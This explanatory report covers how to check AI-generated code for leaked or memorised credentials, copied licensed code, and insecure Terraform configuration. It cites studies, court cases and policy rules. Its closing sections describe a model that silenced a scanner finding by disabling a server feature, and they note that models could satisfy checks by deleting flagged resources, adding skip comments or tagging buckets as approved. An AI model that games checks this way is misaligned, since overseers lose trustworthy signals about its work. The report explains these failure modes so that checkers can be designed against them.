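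The comparison doesn't show that the agent caused the difference. People who use Claude Code may build more software that needs API keys, and GitGuardian points out that developers decide what to accept and push. Documentation is also partly to blame. GitGuardian found 24,008 distinct secrets in configuration files for MCP, a standard for connecting models to outside tools, and notes that popular setup guides recommend putting keys directly into those files.

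If a thousand commits contain 32 secrets, a scanner with 88% recall would miss about four of them. The true number is likely to be higher, because GitGuardian counts only the secrets that its own scanner recognises.

### Credentials from the training data

A model can also output someone else's credentials through memorisation, which means reproducing strings or passages from its training data. Public code contains many credentials. Huang and colleagues tested six tools for this kind of memorisation in 2023 and early 2024.

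They built 900 prompts from GitHub files containing credentials, with 50 files for each of 18 kinds. In every file they deleted the credential and the rest of its line, removed any other credentials they could detect, and asked the tool to fill the gap. The two chat models, Gemini and GPT-3.5, also received the credential's prefix and length, and an instruction to output only the missing string.

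The researchers called an answer plausible if it matched the pattern, looked random, contained no run such as AAAA or ABCD, and contained no common word. They then searched GitHub for each plausible string. A model would almost never generate a long random string that is on GitHub by chance, so they treated any string they found there as evidence of memorisation.

| Tool | Plausible strings | Found on GitHub | Same as the deleted credential |
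|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | 2,702 | 200 | 103 |
| Amazon CodeWhisperer | 129 | 18 | 11 |
| Code Llama 13B | 100 | 24 | 11 |
| Stable Code 3B | 52 | 11 | 2 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 444 | 8 | 3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 94 | 4 | 3 |

In total, 265 of the 3,521 plausible strings (7.5%) were on GitHub. This is a lower bound because the search covers only each repository's main branch, not older versions or deleted files. Copilot's numbers are large partly because it offered up to ten suggestions per prompt. Half of the 265 strings differed from the credential the researchers had deleted, so the model had picked them up from some other file. An attacker can therefore extract a secret without knowing where it came from.

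The researchers had to try the credentials to find out how many were live, and they tried only three kinds of test key, none of which move real money. Two keys worked. Both were Stripe test keys, and both were examples from Stripe's documentation. The researchers did not try any AWS, Google or GitHub credentials, so how many of those were live is unknown.

Niu, Mirza and colleagues (*CodexLeaks*, 2023) searched the output of Codex, the OpenAI model then behind Copilot, for all kinds of personal information. They wrote 512 prompts: 80 by hand, 370 from templates and 62 from files on GitHub. A bare prompt such as `account.password = "` almost never produced an apparent leak. Adding the first character of a password raised the probability from 0.001 to 0.26.

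Niu and colleagues collected five responses to each prompt, 2,560 in all. A statistical test, based on how predictable each response was to the model, cut these to 1,443 that might come from the training data. The researchers kept the 124 that had between 1 and 100 hits on GitHub, reasoning that a string with thousands of hits is not a secret. Two of them read those 124 and judged 43 to be leaks. Most were birth dates, email addresses and phone numbers. Only two were passwords or tokens, and one was a private key. Even those may overstate the danger, since one password example printed in the paper begins with `$2a$10$`, which marks a scrambled form of a password, not the password itself. The researchers did not try any of them on an account. They attribute the low number of secrets to GitHub's scanner, which had been warning users to remove them.

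Both studies show that models memorise credentials, but neither found a model outputting a working credential that put its owner at risk. Both tested models that are now old. The two chat models from early 2024 produced the fewest memorised strings, which is mildly encouraging, but two models are weak evidence about current ones. GitGuardian's leak rates count every secret in a commit, so they don't separate secrets a model memorised from those a developer pasted in.

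The computer a current coding agent runs on is probably a richer source of working credentials than the agent's training data. GitGuardian analysed 6,943 machines that a malware campaign called Shai-Hulud 2 had compromised and found 33,185 distinct secrets on them. An agent that can read files containing such secrets can copy a live key into the code it writes.

### Asking the issuing service

When a scanner finds a GitHub token in a model's answer, the text doesn't show whether the model memorised the token or made it up, whether the token still works, or who owns it.

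The checksum at the end of a GitHub token is strong evidence of whether the model made the token up. A model would have to calculate a CRC32 to invent a token with a correct checksum, so a correct checksum suggests that GitHub once issued the token, and a wrong one suggests that the model invented it. Huang and colleagues did not use this test on Copilot's suggestions for personal access tokens, 27% of which passed their plausibility filters. For credentials without a checksum, someone has to search public code or the training data for a match.

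Only the issuing service can confirm whether a credential is live, and checking with it greatly reduces false alarms. When Basak and colleagues switched on TruffleHog's verification, its precision rose from 6% to 90% and its alerts fell from nearly 100,000 to 611. The remaining errors included dummy web addresses that contained a username and password.

Keeping only verified alerts discards most of the real secrets. About 550 of the 611 verified alerts were real, but so were 5,426 of the unverified ones. Many of those unverified secrets had probably expired, but a secret can also fail verification because the scanner has no test for that service or because the service didn't answer. TruffleHog did not report an active secret if it couldn't reach the service. A database password may work only inside a company's network, where an outside scanner can't try it. GitGuardian estimates that a team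 that relies on validation to set its priorities misses 46% of critical secrets. Unverified secrets should therefore stay on the list of alerts, below the verified ones.

A live result doesn't prove harm either. The two Stripe keys worked and endangered nobody.

Verification also sends the string to a third party. This is harmless if the string goes to the company that issued it, but the scanner has only guessed who that is. A scanner that tries loosely matching strings on many services may send one company's secret to another. MongoDB reports that on the source code of GitLab, a code-hosting platform, TruffleHog made 15,624 network requests and Kingfisher made 17, and each verified six secrets. Testing a memorised credential also means using a stranger's key without permission, so Huang and colleagues limited themselves to test keys.

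### Blocking the output and revoking the credential

A scanner can stop a memorised secret from reaching the user. Copilot has an optional filter that compares each suggestion, along with about 150 characters around it, with public code. Huang and colleagues switched it on and describe its effect on memorised secrets as small, but the effect appears larger judging by their percentages. The number of plausible strings fell from 2,702 to 1,396 and the memorised share from about 7% to about 5%, so the number of memorised strings fell from 200 to roughly 70. The similar filter in CodeWhisperer changed almost nothing.

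Even a perfect filter would leave the secret in the model's weights, the numbers set during training. Someone who uses the model through a product without the filter can still extract it. With open models such as Code Llama, anyone can download the weights and run them unfiltered. A user could also ask for the string in pieces or in an encoding that the filter doesn't recognise. Cleaning the training data helps only future models, because the company has to train again from scratch. Unlearning tries to remove particular strings from an existing model by changing the model itself.

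When the issuing service revokes a credential, every copy stops working at once, including those in the model's weights, in old commits and on other people's computers. The model can still output the string, but nobody can log in with it. A memorised credential is therefore easier to deal with than a memorised medical record, which nobody can revoke.

Secret scanning works best when no person has to act. *New token formats and secret scanning* describes how Vercel, a web hosting company, automatically revokes its own credentials when GitHub's scanner finds them in public repositories or npm packages. Speed matters because attackers can start using a leaked AWS key within a minute, according to research that Basak and colleagues cite. However, any program that still depends on a revoked key will fail until its owner installs a new one.

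Many owners never revoke their leaked credentials. GitGuardian retested credentials that it had confirmed as valid in 2022, and more than 64% still worked in January 2026. Someone who finds a stranger's key in a model's output can't revoke it, only report it to the service or the owner. Revocation also doesn't recover data that an attacker has already taken, and cancelling a leaked password on one site doesn't protect the owner's other accounts that use the same password.

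## Checking generated code for licence violations

An open-source licence lets anyone reuse code on certain conditions. Permissive licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0 mainly require that copies keep the author's copyright notice and the licence text. Copyleft licences such as the GNU General Public License (GPL) also require that software built from the code carry the same licence. If a model reproduces someone's function without the notice at the top of the original file, the user cannot tell from the output that any condition applies.

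To find a violation, a checker has to establish whether the output matches existing code, which licence covers that code, and whether the use breaks the licence. *Applying the Chinese Wall Reverse Engineering Technique* (Hanmongkolchai, 2025) gives an example from 2021, when the programmer Armin Ronacher showed Copilot reproducing the fast inverse square root function from the game Quake, including the comments. A program can find that match by comparing text. Identifying the licence requires a record of where the code came from. The game's source is under version 2 of the GPL, but other projects have copied the function, so the checker may match one of them instead. Whether the use breaks the licence depends on what a company does with the program. The GPL's conditions on sharing source code apply when someone distributes the software, so a company may run the function on its own servers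 but probably can't ship the same code in a closed-source game.

### Scanners that read manifests and notices

Many licence scanners check a project's manifest rather than its code. They look up the licence that each package declares and compare it with a list of licences the company permits. This reliably catches whole packages, such as a GPL package that a model adds to `requirements.txt`. But if the model writes the body of a GPL function into `utils.py`, the scanner misses it because the manifest doesn't change.

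Other scanners search the files themselves for licence notices, which is fairly easy. In *LiCoEval*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2024) used keywords and rules to identify licences from file headers, then checked 352 results by hand and found no errors. But a model asked for one function will usually write it without the header of the file it came from.

### Matching snippets by fingerprint

To find a copied function, a snippet matcher has to compare the generated code with an index of public code. Comparing every line with every public file would take too long, so the matcher reduces each file to fingerprints, which are numbers computed from short runs of tokens (single names, numbers or symbols).

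Suppose the index contains the line `total = total + price * qty`. It has seven tokens and therefore five runs of three:

1. `total = total`
2. `= total +`
3. `total + price`
4. `+ price *`
5. `price * qty`

The matcher converts each run to a number with a hash function, which always gives the same number for the same run and almost always gives different numbers for different runs. To save space, it keeps only some of the numbers. A common method called winnowing slides a window along the sequence and keeps the smallest number in each window. If five runs hash to 41, 17, 63, 25 and 58, and the window covers three numbers, the smallest numbers in the three windows are 17, 17 and 25, so the index stores 17 and 25.

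Any copied stretch of at least five tokens contains at least one full window. The method keeps the smallest number in that window for both the original and the copy, so the matcher will find the copy. In general, with runs of *k* tokens and windows of *w* numbers, the method always finds copies of *k* + *w* − 1 tokens or more, but it may miss shorter ones.

If someone renames the variables, the line becomes `s = s + p * n`. Every run contained at least one variable name, so all five runs change and no fingerprint matches. The usual remedy is to replace every name with the same placeholder before computing fingerprints, so that both lines become `ID = ID + ID * ID`. But an unrelated line such as `fare = base + rate * km` also becomes `ID = ID + ID * ID`, so its fingerprints match too, even though it isn't a copy.

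| Line compared with the index | Runs shared, names kept | Runs shared, names replaced |
|---|---|---|
| `total = total + price * qty` | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| `s = s + p * n` (copy with new names) | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| `fare = base + rate * km` (unrelated) | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

The matcher could instead number the variables in the order they appear. The renamed copy would still match and the fare line would not, but adding one variable at the top of a function would change all the later numbers. Requiring a longer match also reduces false matches, because unrelated programs rarely share long stretches of structure, but it misses short copies. None of these methods reliably detects a thorough rewrite that reorders the statements or replaces a loop with a library call.

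### Filters in coding assistants

The Copilot filter that Huang and colleagues tested makes this kind of comparison before the user sees a suggestion. The user or the company's administrator chooses whether Copilot withholds or shows matching suggestions. If it shows them, a reference feature lists the repositories that contain the match and their declared licences. Amazon's coding assistant has a similar reference tracker, which reports the source and licence when a suggestion resembles open-source training data.

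The evidence suggests that blocking misses some memorised content. In Huang and colleagues' test, about a third of the memorised credentials got through. Xu and colleagues cite an October 2022 complaint by the developer Tim Davis that Copilot produced large chunks of his code, without its licence, while the setting was on "block". Both observations are several years old, and GitHub may have improved the filter since.

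Hanmongkolchai notes that blocking may not stop partial matches. Blocking also works poorly for existing open-source projects, where the assistant often has to repeat public code.

### LiCoEval's test for copying

A match doesn't prove copying, because two programmers given the same small task may write the same code. Under US copyright law, a court can infer copying without evidence of access if two works are so alike that independent creation is implausible, which lawyers call striking similarity. This idea is useful for checking models because most companies don't disclose their training data, but the law sets no numerical threshold for it.

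Xu and colleagues tested WizardCoder, an open model whose training data is public, on two groups of 10,000 Python functions. The ACCESSED group came from the model's training data. The UNSEEN group came from repositories with restrictive licences, which the builders of the training data had tried to exclude. The researchers also removed any function from this group that resembled one in the training data. For each function, they gave WizardCoder the start of the file, the function's signature and its description, and had it write the body.

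They measured how similar each result was to the original text in three ways and kept the highest score. Similarity alone did not separate the groups. WizardCoder occasionally scored a perfect 1 on UNSEEN functions, mostly short and simple ones. Long functions with high scores came mainly from the ACCESSED group, and so did identical comments. The researchers therefore required all four of the following:

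- the original function body has more than 10 lines
- its cyclomatic complexity, a count of the separate paths through the code, is above 3
- the similarity score is above 0.6
- at least one comment is identical.

In the first test, 24 outputs met this standard, all from the ACCESSED group. The researchers then drew 10,000 new functions of each kind and ran them through WizardCoder and Poro, a general model with the same code in its training data. Another 33 outputs met the standard, again all from code the models had seen. Five developers and three software lawyers reviewed those 33 pairs without knowing where they came from. On average, reviewers ruled out independent creation in 32 of the pairs.

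So the standard's precision is very high, at least for these models. A stronger model might write code closer to an original it has never seen. The UNSEEN group was also an easy test, because removing everything that resembled the training data would have removed many common idioms.

Xu and colleagues concede that the standard may have poor recall, and one of their examples shows why. WizardCoder wrote a 27-line function for reporting results to Amazon's cloud service that scored 0.88 for similarity to the original. It fell below the standard because its complexity was only 2 and it shared no comments with the original. The researchers consider the case ambiguous, so even a careful reviewer couldn't say whether it counts as a miss. Nobody can calculate recall or a residual rate without an agreed number of true copies.

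### Results for 14 models

The researchers next built a benchmark of 4,187 Python functions from widely reused files with a licence in the header. About 73% had permissive licences and 27% had copyleft ones. They had fourteen models write the function bodies and, whenever an output met the standard, asked the model which licence applied. The table shows results for six of the models.

| Model | Strikingly similar outputs | Permissive licences named correctly | Copyleft licences named correctly |
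|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 47 (1.12%) | 85% of 41 | 0 of 6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84 (2.01%) | 71% of 79 | 2 of 5 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 37 (0.88%) | 0% of 36 | 0 of 1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 41 (0.98%) | 62% of 39 | 0 of 2 |
| Codestral 22B | 91 (2.17%) | 77% of 87 | 0 of 4 |
| Qwen2 7B | 20 (0.48%) | 95% of 20 | no cases |

The paper's headline range of 0.88% to 2.01% covers only the three models best at programming: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-Coder-V2. Across all 14 models, the range was 0% to 2.17%.

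A company can't use these percentages to work out how much of its own code is copied. The prompts contained the real header comments, imports and description of a popular file, so they were more likely than ordinary requests to produce memorised code. But the researchers compared each output only with the function they were looking for, so they would have missed code copied from anywhere else.

The copyleft results are bad but rest on very few cases. The 14 models together produced 25 strikingly similar copies of copyleft functions, and only Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave any correct answers, two in total. Those two answers are why it scored higher than GPT-4o on the paper's overall compliance measure, which gives copyleft accuracy the most weight.

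The models copied copyleft code much less often than permissive code. Copyleft functions made up 27% of the benchmark but under 6% of the copies. Some developers leave copyleft files out of their training data, which may explain part of the gap.

Asking the model for the licence is internal feedback, so it has all the weaknesses of a model judging its own work. A checker can instead use an index to find the matching file and read the licence from its header, which would have been a better source for every model in the table.

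### Copyleft code and the effect of context

Developers usually ask for functions that fit into existing code. Colombo, Mariani and colleagues (2025), in *On the Possibility of Breaking Copyleft Licenses When Reusing Code*, tested how this surrounding code affects copying. They asked GPT-4 Turbo to write each of 7,347 Java methods five times. The methods each had at least 10 lines of code and came from popular projects under copyleft and similar licences.

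For comparison, the researchers used JPlag, a plagiarism detector that compares tokens and so ignores many superficial changes. A score of 1 means that all the tokens match. After inspecting a selection of results, they treated scores above 0.7 as suspicious. Because Java classes group related methods, they could vary how much of the original class the model saw.

| What the model received | Average of five answers above 0.7 | At least one answer above 0.7 |
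|---|---|---|
| The method's signature and description | 1.48% | 3.35% |
| The same, plus the rest of the class | 9.73% | 19.50% |

Even simple surrounding code raised the share of methods with an average above 0.7. The researchers took 631 methods that had looked suspicious when the model was given the whole class, and gave it only the class's getters and setters, short methods that read or change a single value. Of the 631, 9.66% had an average above 0.7, compared with 4.12% when the model was given no surrounding code.

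Colombo and colleagues conclude that accepting one piece of copyleft code makes further copying more likely. They may be right, but their experiment doesn't establish it. The rest of a class shows which variables and helper functions exist, so even a programmer who had never seen the original would come closer to it with that context. The study has no equivalent of the UNSEEN group to separate memory from good guesses. The prompt also contained nearly a whole class from a copyleft project, and a developer using that much of the project's code already has to comply with its licence.

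The researchers told the model to "not copy any known implementation" when prompting it for 233 methods that had produced close matches, but the scores did not change significantly. Raising the temperature to 2, the maximum, reduced the number of these methods with at least one suspicious answer from 156 to 132, but high temperatures also tend to make code less correct.

The study is newer than LiCoEval, but it tests GPT-4 Turbo, which is also one of LiCoEval's 14 models, so both studies describe models that are now old. In LiCoEval, 0.60% of GPT-4 Turbo's outputs were strikingly similar, compared with 19.50% matching in the newer study. The gap comes from differences in language, prompts, number of attempts and definition of a match, so neither number means much without its definition.

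### False alarms, misses and wrong licences

One of the closest matches in the Java study may well be a false alarm. GPT-4 Turbo reproduced a method called `minimumBribes` with a similarity of 1.0, including the message "Too chaotic". The study presents this as a striking case because the description given to the model was so vague. But the method solves a well-known exercise on the practice site HackerRank that requires that exact message, and many people have published similar solutions. The model probably memorised the answer, but not necessarily from the copyleft project.

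The same difficulty affects any popular piece of code. Half of the functions in LiCoEval come from files that appear in 54 or more projects, and one file appears in 42,476. A matcher that finds such a function returns a long list of repositories, and their licences may differ. Some of these licences will be wrong. Hanmongkolchai describes "license laundering", in which people republish copyrighted work under a licence they had no right to give. The header of a file also sometimes names a different licence from the repository as a whole, which is why Xu and colleagues found copyleft code in WizardCoder's training data even though its builders had excluded repositories under copyleft licences.

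A licence field in an index records what someone claimed and doesn't establish who owns the code. The oldest copy in the index is often the best guide, but it may itself have come from a private repository or a website that the index doesn't cover. LiCoEval largely avoids this problem by leaving out functions with two licences and those marked as copied from elsewhere, but a working checker can't skip such code.

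Licence checks miss copied code for two main reasons. The original may not be in the index, for example because it is private, hosted on another service, or newer than the last update. Or the model may paraphrase the original closely enough to raise a legal question but change enough tokens to avoid a match.

Comparing what programs do, instead of how they are written, would not solve the paraphrase problem. Copyright protects expression, not ideas, so two programs may lawfully do the same thing. In the traditional "Chinese wall" method, one team of engineers writes a specification of an existing product, and a second team that has never seen the product writes new software from that specification. Phoenix Technologies used this method to clone the IBM PC's BIOS, the software that starts the machine, and a checker that looked only at behaviour would flag the clone.

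### Doe v. GitHub and GEMA v OpenAI

Courts have not set a threshold for checkers to use. In the main US class action about generated code, programmers who published code on GitHub sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI because Copilot and OpenAI's coding tool Codex could reproduce their code without the author's name, copyright notice or licence terms. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act calls these details copyright management information, and section 1202(b) forbids intentionally removing or altering them without permission.

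The district court dismissed this claim because the programmers had not alleged that the output was identical to their code. Bersh (2026) argued in the *Stanford Law Review* that cases about language models should keep this requirement because exact matches are clear and technically avoidable. Keeping it would have made automatic checking easier, since exact matches are the only kind of copying a program can find reliably.

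On 16 September 2026, the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal but did not require identical text. According to National Law Review's *DMCA Requirements for CMI Removal Not Always Met in AI Code Writing*, the court called "identicality" a "misnomer" and held that small cosmetic changes don't necessarily protect someone who copies a work and strips its notice. Identical text is only evidence that someone removed the notice.

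The claim failed because of how the programmers had described Copilot. In *Doe v. GitHub, Inc*, Judge Miller (2026) wrote that, on the programmers' own account, the tools don't take the information off an existing copy but "create new works that never contained that information". National Law Review's *New Code, Old Rules* contrasts this with a search engine, which retrieves stored files. The programmers would have had a stronger case if Copilot worked that way. A checker that compares two pieces of text can't distinguish retrieved code from newly generated code, because either process could produce the same output.

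The court expressly did not decide whether Copilot's output infringes copyright. It also declined to consider whether the companies broke the law by removing notices before training, because the programmers had forfeited that argument in the district court. Two claims for breach of contract are still before the district court. The court accepted that the programmers faced a substantial risk of having their code reproduced. Khurana & Khurana's *Generated, Not Copied* (2026) notes that the allegations supporting this included research on memorisation and the existence of GitHub's duplicate filter.

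A German court had taken a less favourable view of memorisation in November 2025. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs, which ChatGPT reproduced in response to simple prompts. The Munich Regional Court held that a model that has memorised lyrics contains a copy of them, and that both the copy and the output infringe copyright. It held OpenAI, not its users, responsible for the output. The judgment was open to appeal.

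The two decisions don't directly contradict each other. The Ninth Circuit was interpreting a US rule about removing notices and had only the programmers' allegations before it, while the Munich court was applying the German right of reproduction to lyrics that the model had been shown to produce. Lyrics are also easier to protect by copyright than a short function whose form follows from its purpose. But if courts apply the Munich reasoning to code, filtering the output will not be enough to keep the company that runs the model from infringing, because the copy in the weights would itself be an infringement.

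### What to do with a match

A company that uses generated code can avoid most of these legal questions by rejecting every long match, whatever its licence. The checker then only has to find copies, which is what it does best. It reliably finds long, nearly verbatim copies of code in its index, but catches only some copies that are shorter or altered. Checking the code cannot establish whether a particular use breaks a licence.

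Rejecting a match is a small loss if the developer can easily write the function another way. Telling GPT-4 Turbo not to copy had little effect, so asking the same model to try again is a weak remedy, and the replacement needs to go through the matcher as well. If the code is worth keeping, someone has to find the original project and follow its licence terms. For a permissive licence, that usually means adding the notice the model left out. For a copyleft licence, someone who knows how the company will distribute the program has to decide whether the company can accept the conditions.

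## Checking generated infrastructure configuration against written policy

Companies that rent servers, databases and storage from a cloud provider often describe what they want in text files, a practice called infrastructure as code. Terraform, the most widely used tool for this, reads such files and creates the resources on Amazon's AWS, Microsoft's Azure or another cloud. CloudFormation does the same for AWS alone. Kubernetes, which runs applications across a group of machines, takes files called manifests. Models can write all of these. A mistake takes effect as soon as someone deploys the file, so one wrong setting can open a company's storage to the whole internet. (Passwords and keys in these files are a matter for secret scanners.)

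Infrastructure configuration files are easier to check than ordinary programs because they are declarative, meaning they describe the desired result rather than the steps to reach it. Whether a Python script makes a storage bucket public may depend on values computed while it runs. A Terraform file can also contain variables and functions, but Terraform works most of them out before it changes anything. This produces a list of resources and their settings, which a program can search like a database. Writing the rules for such a search as code is called policy-as-code.

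### A public bucket and a deleted database

Suppose a developer asks a model for somewhere to keep monthly reports, and the model writes this:

```
resource "aws_s3_bucket" "reports" {
  bucket = "acme-reports"
}

resource "aws_s3_bucket_acl" "reports" {
  bucket = aws_s3_bucket.reports.id
  acl    = "public-read"
}
```

The first block creates a bucket in S3, the AWS file storage service. The second lets anyone read the files in it. (AWS blocks public access to new buckets by default, so a working version also needs a few lines that switch the block off.)

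The command `terraform plan` compares the file with the state, Terraform's record of what already exists, and works out what to change. A second command, `terraform show -json`, converts the plan to JSON, a common data format. Shortened, the entry for the second block looks like this:

```
{
  "address": "aws_s3_bucket_acl.reports",
  "type": "aws_s3_bucket_acl",
  "change": {
    "actions": ["create"],
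    "after": { "acl": "public-read" },
    "after_unknown": { "bucket": true, "id": true }
  }
}
```

Open Policy Agent (OPA) is an open-source program that applies rules to data of this kind. Its rule language is called Rego, and a rule against public buckets takes a few lines:

```
package terraform.review

deny contains msg if {
  some r in input.resource_changes
  r.type == "aws_s3_bucket_acl"
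  r.change.after.acl in {"public-read", "public-read-write"}
  msg := sprintf("%s makes a bucket public", [r.address])
}
```

The rule adds a message to `deny` for each planned change that meets both conditions. Here the verdict is a single message, `aws_s3_bucket_acl.reports makes a bucket public`. OPA only returns the verdict, so the company must set its deployment pipeline to stop when `deny` is not empty. The pipeline should also deploy the saved plan that OPA checked, because a newly computed plan might differ.

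A second rule blocks any plan that deletes a database:

```
deny contains msg if {
  some r in input.resource_changes
  r.type in {"aws_db_instance", "aws_rds_cluster"}
  "delete" in r.change.actions
  msg := sprintf("%s would be deleted", [r.address])
}
```

This rule catches a mistake that is easy to overlook in the file. Suppose a model renames `aws_db_instance.main` to `aws_db_instance.orders` while tidying up a project. Unless it also adds a `moved` block to record the new name, Terraform plans to delete the old database and create an empty one, even though no line in the file mentions a deletion. Some changes to settings also require Terraform to replace a resource, and the rule catches these because the plan lists a replacement as a deletion and a creation. The rule doesn't cover commands that someone runs directly in a shell or a database.

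A policy can also score a plan. The policy in Open Policy Agent's *Terraform* tutorial gives 10 points for creating an auto-scaling group (a pool of servers that grows with demand), 100 for deleting one, and 1 for creating a single server, and it approves plans that score below 30. A plan that creates one group and one server scores 11 and passes, while a plan that creates three groups and one server scores 31 and fails.

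### Scanning the file or the plan

Checkov, KICS and Trivy are free scanners that come with ready-made rules. For Kubernetes alone, *A Comparison of Kubernetes Compliance Standards and Configuration Scanners* (2026) counts more than 110 checks in Checkov, 140 in KICS and 160 in Trivy. Teams often run them on the source files, which is quick and needs no access to the cloud account. Scanning the plan takes more setup but covers more.

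| What the check needs to see | Source file | Plan |
|---|---|---|
| A setting written out in full | Yes | Yes |
| A setting that comes from a variable | Only if the scanner can work out the value | Yes, if the value is known before deployment |
| Resources inside an external module (a reusable package of configuration) | Only if the scanner has the module's files | Yes |
| A deletion or replacement | No | Yes |
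| A value that the cloud assigns during deployment | No | No |
| A separate resource that someone created by hand | No | No |
| The combined effect of several permissions | Only if a rule calculates it | Only if a rule calculates it |

Some important values are unknown until the cloud assigns them at deployment. In the tutorial's plan, these include the new server's public address, subnet and security groups (its firewall rules), so no rule applied to that plan can establish whether the internet will be able to reach the server. A rule that looks for a forbidden value will not flag a plan if the value is missing. A stricter policy also holds back any plan that lists an important setting under `after_unknown`.

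For resources created by hand, the Open Policy Agent project suggests giving the policy extra data, such as an inventory of the servers in the account. Permissions are harder to check because some look fairly harmless alone but are dangerous together. For example, if one permission lets a role create small programs and another lets it attach any other role to them, the role can run code with an administrator's rights. *TerraProbe* (Alsaid, Nebolisa and Abbas, 2026) recommends comparing the effective permissions before and after a change, with a tool such as AWS's IAM Access Analyzer.

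A plan check also requires Terraform to produce a plan, which it often can't do for generated files. Vargas, Mansilha and Kreutz (2026), in *Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform*, had seven models write Terraform for 17 AWS tasks. Depending on the model, Terraform could plan between 73% and 94% of the files that had passed its validity check. Of the 413 failures, 346 occurred because the model declared a variable without giving it a value, which a company could fix by supplying one. Planning can also run programs named in the configuration, so the pipeline should plan untrusted files in isolation and with read-only credentials.

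### What scanners find in generated files

Vargas and colleagues scanned the valid files with Checkov and Trivy. When the prompt didn't mention security, almost every file failed. Among the files they compared, only one from any model passed Checkov, and no model had more than five that passed Trivy. When the prompt listed the scanners' own rules, 124 of Claude Opus 4's 134 files passed Trivy, but only 31 passed Checkov. Of GPT-5.4's 146 files, 24 passed Trivy and two passed Checkov.

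Across all seven models under the detailed prompt, the two scanners agreed on 441 of 646 files. The other 205 all passed Trivy and failed Checkov. Part of the disagreement comes from the scoring, because any failed rule counted as a Checkov failure, while Trivy's low-severity findings didn't count. The two Checkov rules that files failed most often require event notifications on a bucket and a copy of its contents in a second region. A bucket without either may be safe, so a Checkov failure is weak evidence of harm. A company that blocks every file that fails Checkov will block nearly everything its models write, and would do better to enforce a short list of rules it cares about.

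In *Compared to What?*, Shaw (2026) ran all three scanners on 1,196 generated files from 12 model configurations. Checkov reported 14,017 findings, KICS 14,033 and Trivy 10,753. Shaw did not measure how many findings overlapped, so the near-identical totals for Checkov and KICS don't show that they flagged the same faults.

Shaw also scanned 634 templates written by people. Among files with similar numbers of resources, the models' files had 3.2 to 3.9 times as many findings per resource as the human ones. The gap was largest in files with a single resource, which reviewers are most likely to approve without a close look. However, 52 of the 100 prompts asked for something insecure, such as a server with an open port for remote login. Without those prompts, the ratio was between 2.4 and 4.2, depending on the model and on how the prompts were classified. The comparison is rough because the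 human templates were not written for the same tasks, and many were published examples that may have been deliberately minimal.

Neither study reports the scanners' precision or recall for real harm, or a residual rate, which would depend on them. A finding shows that a file breaks a rule, not that an attacker could exploit the violation. Good labels would also be hard to get. Three cloud-security practitioners rated a sample of Shaw's tasks, and their agreement on whether a task involved a meaningful security decision was barely better than chance.

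Earlier research measured how accurately detectors find "security smells", coding patterns that can lead to weaknesses. *Security Smells in Ansible and Chef Scripts* (2019) reports high precision and recall for a detector called SLAC on its own labelled scripts, but warns that SLAC may do worse on other scripts. *GLITCH* (Saavedra, 2022) reports higher precision and recall than earlier detectors on Ansible, Chef and Puppet, three older configuration tools. These results are for code written by people.

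### Wrong rules and missing rules

Errors in these checks usually come from the rules rather than the program that applies them. The program mostly compares values, and a bug in that would affect every user, so someone would soon notice it. A mistake that stops a rule from ever reporting a violation can go unnoticed for years, because the output is the same as when every configuration complies.

The scoring policy in Open Policy Agent's tutorial is supposed to hold back any plan that changes IAM, AWS's permissions system, but it looks for resources of type `aws_iam`, which doesn't exist. The real types have names like `aws_iam_role` and `aws_iam_policy`. A plan that only creates a new administrator role therefore scores 0 and passes. A plan that only deletes a database also passes, because the policy gives points for just two types of resource. The policy is meant for teaching, but people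 do copy code from tutorials.

Models make similar mistakes when they write the rules. *ARPaCCino* (2025) describes a system that turns plain-language policies into Rego. The paper's example policy is "Allow only virtual machines with 4 cores". The generated rule looks for a `cpu` setting and reports a violation if the number of cores isn't 4. It searches only the main part of the plan, so it misses machines inside external modules. It would also accept any ordinary AWS server. AWS identifies a server's size by a name such as `t2.micro`, so the plan has no `cpu` setting to check. A simple safeguard is to test each rule on one plan that it should block and one that it should allow, for every provider in use.

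The scripts around a scanner can also fail. Shaw found that one script had silently discarded a scanner's reports for every model with a full stop in its name. Another fault made one scanner's findings count as zero for 10 of the 12 configurations. The results looked plausible both times, so a pipeline should confirm that the scanner read every file and regularly include a file known to be bad.

### When a public bucket is right

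The rule against public buckets would also block a bucket that holds the pages of a public website, where `public-read` may be exactly what the company wants. The policy therefore has to contain a fact that the configuration doesn't. One way is to keep a list of buckets that are meant to be public:

```
approved(r) if r.change.after.bucket in data.public_buckets
```

In Rego, `data` holds information that the company supplies separately from the plan. Adding the line `not approved(r)` to the first rule exempts the buckets on the list. If the plan doesn't contain a bucket's name, as in the reports example, the rule still blocks that bucket.

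The list has to be stored where the model can't edit it. If a tag in the Terraform file could mark a bucket as approved, a model could add the tag. HashiCorp's *Defining OPA Policies* describes one arrangement, in which HCP Terraform, the company's hosted service, evaluates the rules on its own infrastructure and can apply them to every project.

Within a stated scope, a well-tested rule can reliably check a known value in the plan. It can't determine from the code whether a particular bucket should be public. A person has to decide that, and a list of approved public buckets only records the decision.

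### Editing until the scanner is silent

Many teams pass the scanner's findings back to the model and ask it to try again. *IaC-Guard-V* (Chauhan, 2026) tested this on 50 Terraform files from Checkov's own test suite, using Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick. With a single attempt, 32% to 50% of the repairs removed the finding without adding a new one. With up to two retries and feedback from Checkov, 68% to 92% did. On 20 Kubernetes files, both Claude models succeeded every time, even without feedback.

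In one case, Checkov flagged a server template because its disk was not encrypted. Sonnet turned off the server's public address instead of encrypting the disk. Checkov flagged the disk again, and Sonnet fixed it on the second attempt. But if the server had needed its public address, the first edit would have broken the server, and Checkov's report would not have shown that.

Chauhan counts a repair as successful if Checkov can read the file, no longer reports the original finding and reports no new kind of finding. A repair could meet that definition by deleting the flagged resource, or by adding a comment that tells Checkov to skip the rule, a feature meant for justified exceptions. A pipeline should send deleted resources and new skip comments to a person for review.

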